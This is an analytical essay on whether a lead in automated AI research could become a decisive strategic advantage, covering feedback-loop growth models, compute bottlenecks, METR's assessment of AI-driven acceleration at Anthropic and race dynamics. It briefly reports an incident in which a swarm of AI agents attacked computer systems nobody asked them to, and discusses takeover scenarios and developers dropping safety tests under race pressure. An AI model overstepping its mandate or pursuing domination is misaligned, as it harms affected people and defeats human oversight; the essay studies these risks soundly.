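# Would a lead in automated AI research be decisive, and does sharing information about it calm or worsen the race?

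## What is a decisive lead, and why might AI research produce one?

Companies that build artificial intelligence now use their own AI systems to do much of the work of building the next ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Some researchers and executives expect each generation of AI to speed up work on the next until a developer that began slightly ahead is so far ahead that no rival or government can check it. Others expect rivals to copy the leader quickly, progress to level off, or factories, power supplies and laws to hold the leader back. Whoever is right, a developer that thinks a small lead could settle everything already has a strong reason to hurry, and news of its rivals' progress could make it hurry more or let it ease off.

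Suppose two developers both use AI to do AI research, and one is three months ahead. That gap is realistic. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, describes them catching up with closed models in only a few months. If AI improves slowly, the lead is worth about as much as one in any other software business: some customers, some good press, and easier hiring. If AI makes each month of research more productive than the last, those three months could bring more progress than the whole previous year, and it is much less clear what the follower could do about that.

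If both developers learn the exact size of the gap, the leader may conclude that it can spend two months on safety tests and still come first, or it may decide that a three-month lead is too small and drop the tests. The follower may drop its own tests, try to steal the leader's methods, ask its government to step in, or decide that it has lost and look for a deal. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a three-month lead that stopped to do this work would lose its lead halfway through.

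### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom named the extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the project could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, points out in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the project might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

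Most technological leads are far from decisive. A company can sell the best product in its field for years and gain only revenue. Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, includes a reply to Bostrom by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase. In his view, new technologies normally spread because a small group that holds one usually gains most by selling or leasing it. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that states are more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm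 is to steal from everyone else and get away with it.

A military edge is also less than a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three. Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker than it seems because, as Mateusz partly concedes, nobody has much to gain from subduing the island. Mateusz also uses a stricter test than Bostrom did, asking whether a state could impose its values on others without unacceptable moral harm. Whoever held a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense might not care about that harm.

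A lead can also be a temporary monopoly, like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats that monopoly as decisive, on the grounds that America could have struck first and won, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about this case. One thought that a few bombs, quickly replenished, would have let America take over the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and was unlikely to have collapsed after losing a few cities. Neither view can be tested, but the United States did not use its monopoly to rule the world before losing it in 1949.

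The bomb belonged to a country, and a country's lead differs from a developer's. Leopold Aschenbrenner is thinking of democracies and China when he predicts, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". That lead is the gap between the best developer in one country and the best in the other, so a three-month gap between two American companies doesn't measure it. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano finds a decisive advantage plausible for a major power but not for a corporation. Kokotajlo replies that a corporation would not have to fight its government, but might capture it through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery".

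### The frontrunner argument

Bostrom's case for expecting a single project to gain a decisive lead depends mostly on the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In the historical cases he looked at, as Grace summarises them, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a gap of that size, the leader would finish a week-long takeoff before the follower began, but the two projects would go through a takeoff lasting decades more or less side by side.

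The harder case lies in between, where takeoff lasts some months and the follower's takeoff starts before the leader's ends. Bostrom argues that the leader may still have a decisive lead. If takeoff accelerates, most of the increase in capability comes near the end, so a follower that started only slightly later is still far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Leaked ideas, government regulation, or government seizure of the leader's gains can narrow or widen the gap, but the frontrunner argument rests mainly on this acceleration.

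It is easier to judge with two measures kept apart. *Lead time* is how many months the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. The *capability ratio* is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. Treat capability, crudely, as a single number, and let the follower travel the leader's path three months later. Then

capability ratio = 2^(doublings the leader has made in the last three months)

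A three-month lead gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. The leader is twice as capable if it doubles every three months, eight times as capable if it doubles every month, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every half-month.

Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. An earlier argument of his had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time, and he retracted it when he noticed the mistake.

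Lead time measures how long the leader could pause before the follower catches up. The ratio is relevant to who would win a contest held today. It is an open question which of them determines whether a lead is decisive. When a reader suggested to Kokotajlo that decisiveness should depend on the lead in ideas, he answered "maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky".

### What a developer can tell its rivals

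Two rivals seldom know how far ahead one is of the other, so each has to guess from gossip and the other's products and job advertisements. They could tell each other, but "openness" covers several different things. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom treats them separately because he expects each to have different effects.

A developer can reveal how far along it is without revealing its methods. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist had published OpenAI's record the month before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) had already given figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its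 AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Bostrom thinks such disclosure can help governments and the public prepare but may also worsen the race.

A developer can also reveal how it built its systems by sharing code, algorithms or training methods. Bostrom reasons that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors. More of them would then be close to the leader, who would have less time to pause for safety work.

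Information about dangers and methods of control is a separate case. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not lead to too much openness about other things. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, illustrates its use in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He urges every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, which they can do only if they know what happened.

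In practice the kinds are hard to separate. The evaluator METR went into Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders could read METR's conclusion about how far along Anthropic was but couldn't check much of the evidence for it.

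### The chain from research to power

*Automated AI research* is AI research and engineering that AI systems do in place of people. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which those systems help build better ones, which help build the next. Definitions of how much AI must do for the second term to apply vary. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and says the company has not reached that point. A few months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, meaning that AI was increasingly able to build the next generation. The looser sense matters more for a lead, because the loop can widen a gap even while people are still involved.

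A lead in automated AI research becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the loop of AI improving AI accelerates, the follower cannot copy the leader's advances in time, and the leader can turn its lead into power.

A loop in which AI improves AI research accelerates progress only if each round of better AI speeds research up more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. Economists have formalized this condition in growth models. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. According to CSET's report, new data may not settle the disagreement because the two camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works. A good deal of data has come in since, and Amodei dates a drastic speed-up to roughly the summer of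 2026.

Parker Whitfill gives a counterexample based on copying. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then takes GPT-8 and uses it to train GPT-9. The follower is now ahead and has spent far less on research. This works only if the follower can get access to GPT-8, and Whitfill expects leaders to use their best models internally. But Kokotajlo notes that a developer that does not sell its innovations forgoes income and may fall behind competitors that do. The leader therefore has to choose between keeping its best model from the follower and earning money that would help it turn a research lead into power.

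*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that a lead in AI research could turn into power. Once the research effort of AI systems rivals that of all human researchers, the paper argues, it will keep growing far faster than human effort ever has, and a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. The paper lists a takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence as one danger. At that tenfold pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. That is a big lead in weapons or computer security, but a lead of that size has not usually enabled anyone to conquer the world. The argument that the frontrunner's lead would be decisive therefore needs a pace much faster than tenfold, or a lead that grows.

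The argument fails if any one of these points fails, though they are not independent. The faster the loop runs, the more progress the leader makes in the time the follower needs to copy it.

Developers have to act before anyone knows whether the chain holds, so how hard they race depends partly on whether they expect it to. A month of safety testing is easy to accept if coming second means losing a season's sales, but it looks reckless if coming second might mean losing everything, even to a developer that takes the dangers seriously. This is *race pressure*, the incentive to give up safety for speed because a rival might get there first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change which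 laboratory leads.

A follower also reacts differently to news that it is behind if it expects the lead to be decisive. Astral Codex Ten asks the reader to imagine being Russia and hearing that America will have nuclear weapons next year. You would either surrender or "try some desperate gambit" to destroy the programme. A company would consider neither on learning that a competitor's new phone was a year away. The belief that a lead is decisive can do damage even if it is wrong. Mateusz considers an American project that aims at a decisive advantage which is not available. China may respond with its own project, and the two countries could end up in something like the Cold War nuclear stand-off, both worse off than before and neither able to dominate the other.

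## Can a feedback loop turn a small lead into a large one?

Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote this alongside similar remarks from others in the industry. Whether Amodei is right depends largely on how fast research gets harder once people have found the easy improvements.

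### The loop, step by step

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies of it. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, the four copies then running need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

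If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the waits are two months, a month and a half, and a little over a month. If the pattern went on forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before and has twice as many researchers to do it.

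*Returns to research*, written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort so far doubles. It is about 0.63 in the first story and about 1.7 in the second.

A few more steps give an equation for growth. Let S be software efficiency, with S = 1 at the moment when AI takes over all the research, and keep the number of chips fixed. The chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to S, so the research done each year is proportional to S as well. Call the cumulative effort E. By the definition of r, S is proportional to E^r, so the percentage growth of S is r times the percentage growth of E. Each year adds an amount proportional to S to the total, so the percentage growth of E is proportional to S/E. And because E is proportional to S^(1/r), S/E is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). Therefore

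growth rate of S = g0 · S^k, where k = 1 − 1/r

and g0 is the growth rate at the start. If r is above 1, k is positive, and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, k is zero and growth is steadily exponential. If r is below 1, k is negative and growth fades, although software never stops improving altogether. Each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last, which is 63% as long for r = 3 and 35% longer for r = 0.7.

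The equation assumes that ten researchers get as much done in one month as one researcher does in ten months. Eth and Davidson call this unrealistic, because people working at the same time duplicate effort and get in each other's way. Accounting for this would bring every case closer to steady exponential growth.

### A three-month lead on the curve

Suppose g0 is 1 a year. If growth held steady at that rate, software efficiency would multiply by about 2.7 in a year, which is close to the threefold that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use as the recent pace of progress in algorithms. For r = 2 the equation has the solution

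S = (1 − t/2)^(−2)

with t in years. The leader reaches an efficiency of 4 after one year, 100 after 1.8 years and 1,600 after 1.95 years. A follower on the same curve, three months behind, is at about 2.6, 20 and 44 at those moments. Dividing the leader's efficiency by the follower's gives the capability ratio:

| Years since the leader automated its research | Ratio if r = 2 | Ratio if r = 1 | Ratio if r = 2/3 |
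|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| 1.8 | 5 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 1.95 | 36 | 1.28 | 1.14 |

The lead time is three months in every cell, just as Kokotajlo's second car stayed three seconds behind the first.

With r = 2, the formula gives infinity at two years, which is impossible, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by then. Some time earlier, either the software would have become as good as the chips allow, or progress would have been held up by something the equation leaves out, such as experiments. The last row of the table is only eighteen days before the formula reaches infinity, so its 36 is less reliable than the 1.6 and the 5 above it. The ratio also grows much more slowly when r is only slightly above 1. With r = 1.2, the formula takes six years to reach infinity, and the ratio after two years is only about 1.4.

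Two rivals rarely improve at exactly the same pace. Suppose the follower has fewer chips, so that it starts three months late and its software also improves 20% more slowly from any given level. With r = 2, it falls further behind, but its lag never exceeds nine months because the later doublings take both developers so little time. With r = 1, the lag grows by another three months each time efficiency multiplies by 2.7, without limit. Acceleration therefore increases the capability advantage that each month of lead provides, but does little to lengthen the lead.

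### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once an AI could do every task in AI software research. They estimated in March 2025 that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. As models grow, the computing power needed to train one rises faster than the power needed to run one, so they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, they thought perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did AI software research, most of them not on the leading systems.

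The number of copies could overstate the AI workforce if each copy has to think for a long time. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do only the work of a few thousand experts. Even so, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year on current trends (a factor of 2.5 from extra chips times a factor of 10 from efficiency). Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

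Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. This jump may matter as much as r for the size of a lead. If the first doubling takes a month and r = 2, all later doublings fit into the next two and a half months. A leader with a three-month lead would then have software 68 times as efficient as its follower's on the day the follower automated research. With r = 0.7, the loop fades, but the leader's software would still be about five times as efficient that day, though the ratio would shrink afterwards.

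Nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from research by people. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Their best data come from the research group Epoch AI and concern image recognition, where Epoch counted the people who had written relevant papers. Those data give a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in logic. The reinforcement-learning figure measures savings in data, but r is defined in terms of savings in computing power. The image-recognition figure also reflects the computing power needed to *train* a system, while the number of AI researchers a developer can have depends on the computing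 power needed to *run* each one.

They multiply these figures by up to two to account for techniques that developers apply after the main training, and by up to two again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a best guess for r of 1 to 4. They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress took place while the supply of chips was growing. Each adjustment is a judgement, and is big enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. The r = 2 column in the table above is at the top of the final range. They forecast a 30–60% chance of a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning accelerating progress from better software alone, if the number of chips stayed fixed and nobody stepped in to slow it.

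The reduction made to account for a fixed supply of chips might be too small. Researchers may have spent the past decade making easy improvements that became possible each time computers got bigger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first phase of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If that is right, some of the measured progress in software depended on adding chips and would stop once the supply of chips stopped growing.

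### Where the loop stands in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and the computing power used in experiments as research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but so have staff and chips. That puts the return to research at about 1, which is the dividing line.

They also drop the assumption that AI does all the work. Until it does, better software helps research only as far as it makes AI more capable, and only as far as more capable AI makes research more productive. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses, each measured as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

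(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on an index built by Epoch AI. Given their values for the other two terms, the loop is strong enough only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs.

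That answer could easily change with different estimates. One estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be past it. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

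While AI can do only part of the research, more copies of the same AI help little with the rest. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore splits S into efficiency, which gets more work out of each chip, and capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could give the remaining 5% twenty times as much attention. That would be a huge speed-up, but it would grow no further until AI learned some of those tasks too.

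### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need to test their ideas as well as think of them. Tests take computing power, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips, so even a million automated researchers could end up waiting for the same machines.

How far a feedback loop can widen a lead depends on how well researchers' thinking can replace computing power, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose a laboratory in which researchers and chips count equally increases its number of researchers 100-fold but adds no chips. If σ = 2, it makes progress about 30 times as fast, because careful reasoning replaces most of the missing experiments. If σ = 1, progress is 10 times as fast, and if σ = 0.5, it is not quite twice as fast. In that last case, even a million times as many researchers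 would not double the laboratory's speed. Whenever σ is below 1, adding researchers alone can speed up progress only by a limited amount.

Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, chips don't hold back the loop in the long run, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a limit, and growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries get *easier* as software improves. They would have to get so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

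Epoch AI supported the objection with an estimate from American manufacturing, where economists had put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this value would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap anywhere from two to a hundred times the present speed.

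The cap limits how large a capability ratio a three-month lead can produce. If σ is 0.7, the cap is six times the starting pace of the worked example. At that pace, software efficiency multiplies by 4.5 in three months, so the ratio can't exceed 4.5. If σ is 0.83, the cap is 32 times the starting pace, and the ratio could approach 3,000 before diminishing returns slowed both developers down. A small difference in σ could therefore determine whether the frontrunner ends up with a better product or something nobody else can match.

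Forethought gives many reasons for expecting σ in AI research to lie between 0.83 and 1. In the factory data, the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. Eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one. Firms also get better at using a plentiful input once they have had time to reorganise around it, and AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days.

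A better reply, to my mind the only one that attacks the premise, would be about what is actually scarce.

Experiments are the scarce input, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that their number stays fixed because the largest models keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms still improved. Small experiments can also tell researchers a lot about large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

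Forethought also argues that a cap below ten times the present speed is implausible, because unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This argument rests on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low cap instead. Giving researchers and chips equal weight is a weak point in the calculation of the caps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If computing makes up the rest, a σ of 0.83 caps progress at less than 8 times the present speed, compared with 32 times under equal weights. A three-month lead then gives a ratio of less than 7.

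Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ inside AI companies. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so labs' responses should show how readily they substitute one for the other. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments that researchers need to run, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because a unit of computing became cheaper over the period, while an experiment on the scale of the largest models became more expensive.

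Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu based their figures for research computing power on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put it at a third of the power used in training. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues cites a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took only 10%. Whitfill and Wu also worked on that paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests that companies could learn more by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would go with twice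 as much of each.

Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could have the same effect within a year as 100,000 times more training compute. Eth and Davidson's 30–60% was for a much less demanding outcome, which required only that progress accelerate. In practice, the supply of chips would grow too, and a developer with better AI can earn more money and buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

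### Training time and the ceiling

Even if developers can run plenty of experiments, training time may slow the feedback loop. Training a leading system from scratch takes months, so if every generation needs a run of the same length, the loop can repeat only a few times a year. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model.

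If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to raise capability, so r has to be high enough for both. Developers might also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Davidson estimates that retraining would multiply the time from full automation to far superhuman AI by between one and three. Such a delay helps a follower mainly by limiting the leader's progress in any three months to one or two generations of models.

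Some parts of AI research will run out of improvements before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at tasks where it can check its results easily, such as making a program run faster on a chip. A program that already runs at half the chip's theoretical maximum speed can at most double in speed. And if two stages of training each use half the computing power, cutting one stage's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI has not yet learned to improve.

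Software as a whole must have a ceiling too, since a fixed set of chips can run only so many different programs. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above human level. By a rough estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers were training leading systems with close to 10^26 in early 2025. Matching human efficiency at learning would therefore allow a hundredfold gain on its own. There is little evidence about how far efficiency could go past the level of the brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its limits on interviews and calls them "especially speculative". Its author also accepts a critic's point that the range should be much wider, with more weight on really dramatic explosions.

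The leader's maximum advantage depends on the height of the ceiling. If r = 2 again and software can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start, the leader reaches the ceiling after about 1.94 years. The follower's software is then at 41 times its starting efficiency, so the capability ratio peaks at about 25. The ratio falls back to 1 over the next three months as the follower reaches the same ceiling. With a ceiling of a million, the ratio would peak at about 16,000, and the follower would still catch up three months later.

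## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most estimates of r and σ come from research that people did. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and got a closer look at AI-assisted research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company.

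METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence METR could publish relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

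Other versions of the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. METR also warns that Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further progress hard to see.

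*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This finding bears on the dispute over chips and experiments, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

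### A steeper slope or a single jump?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that until METR added unreleased models to its chart, one could validly argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newest of the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there may still have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well.

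nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index also began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI doing the research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be explained by the same change in training, a year later.

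METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Its guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI applies to the present pace. If reasoning training explains why Anthropic sped up, AI assistance could still explain why it has not slowed down again. The evidence that AI assistance is sustaining the pace is mostly redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation is still plausible to anyone outside the company.

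### How much faster are the researchers?

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is no wordier or worse than the old, but others at METR disagree.

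Doubling researchers' output does much less than double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, starts from the doubled pace and infers what AI must be doing for the researchers.

AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of that progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips count equally (the case σ = 1), labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The faster pace also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra settles on about 10 times, as if each researcher did ten days'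 work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

By the same reasoning, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, extra labour alone can't double the pace. Software that improves 2.5 times as fast would therefore rule out a σ that low, unless Anthropic had also given its researchers many more chips for experiments.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but growth in the compute used for experiments may explain part of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. In the model Tadepalli uses, a tenfold increase in labour speeds up software progress about 3.5 times, and adding a tenfold increase in research chips raises that to ten times. Tadepalli estimates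 that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once these chips are counted. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides up its computing power, so its 80% figure is hard to defend against this objection.

If Tadepalli is right, there is still a feedback loop, because AI was Anthropic's reason to buy the chips. But the loop depends on money and chip factories as well as software, so a follower with equally good AI and fewer chips would gain less from it.

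### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company crosses it when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's role in the research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

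Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read a private version that expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

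In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra interprets METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

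The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. METR's baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already giving some help, so the speed-up relative to research without AI could be larger. But the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

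The two organisations had disagreed about evidence before. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic appears to have been in that situation by the autumn.

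### Time horizons

METR also measures public models, which outsiders can test for themselves. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster than the person would.

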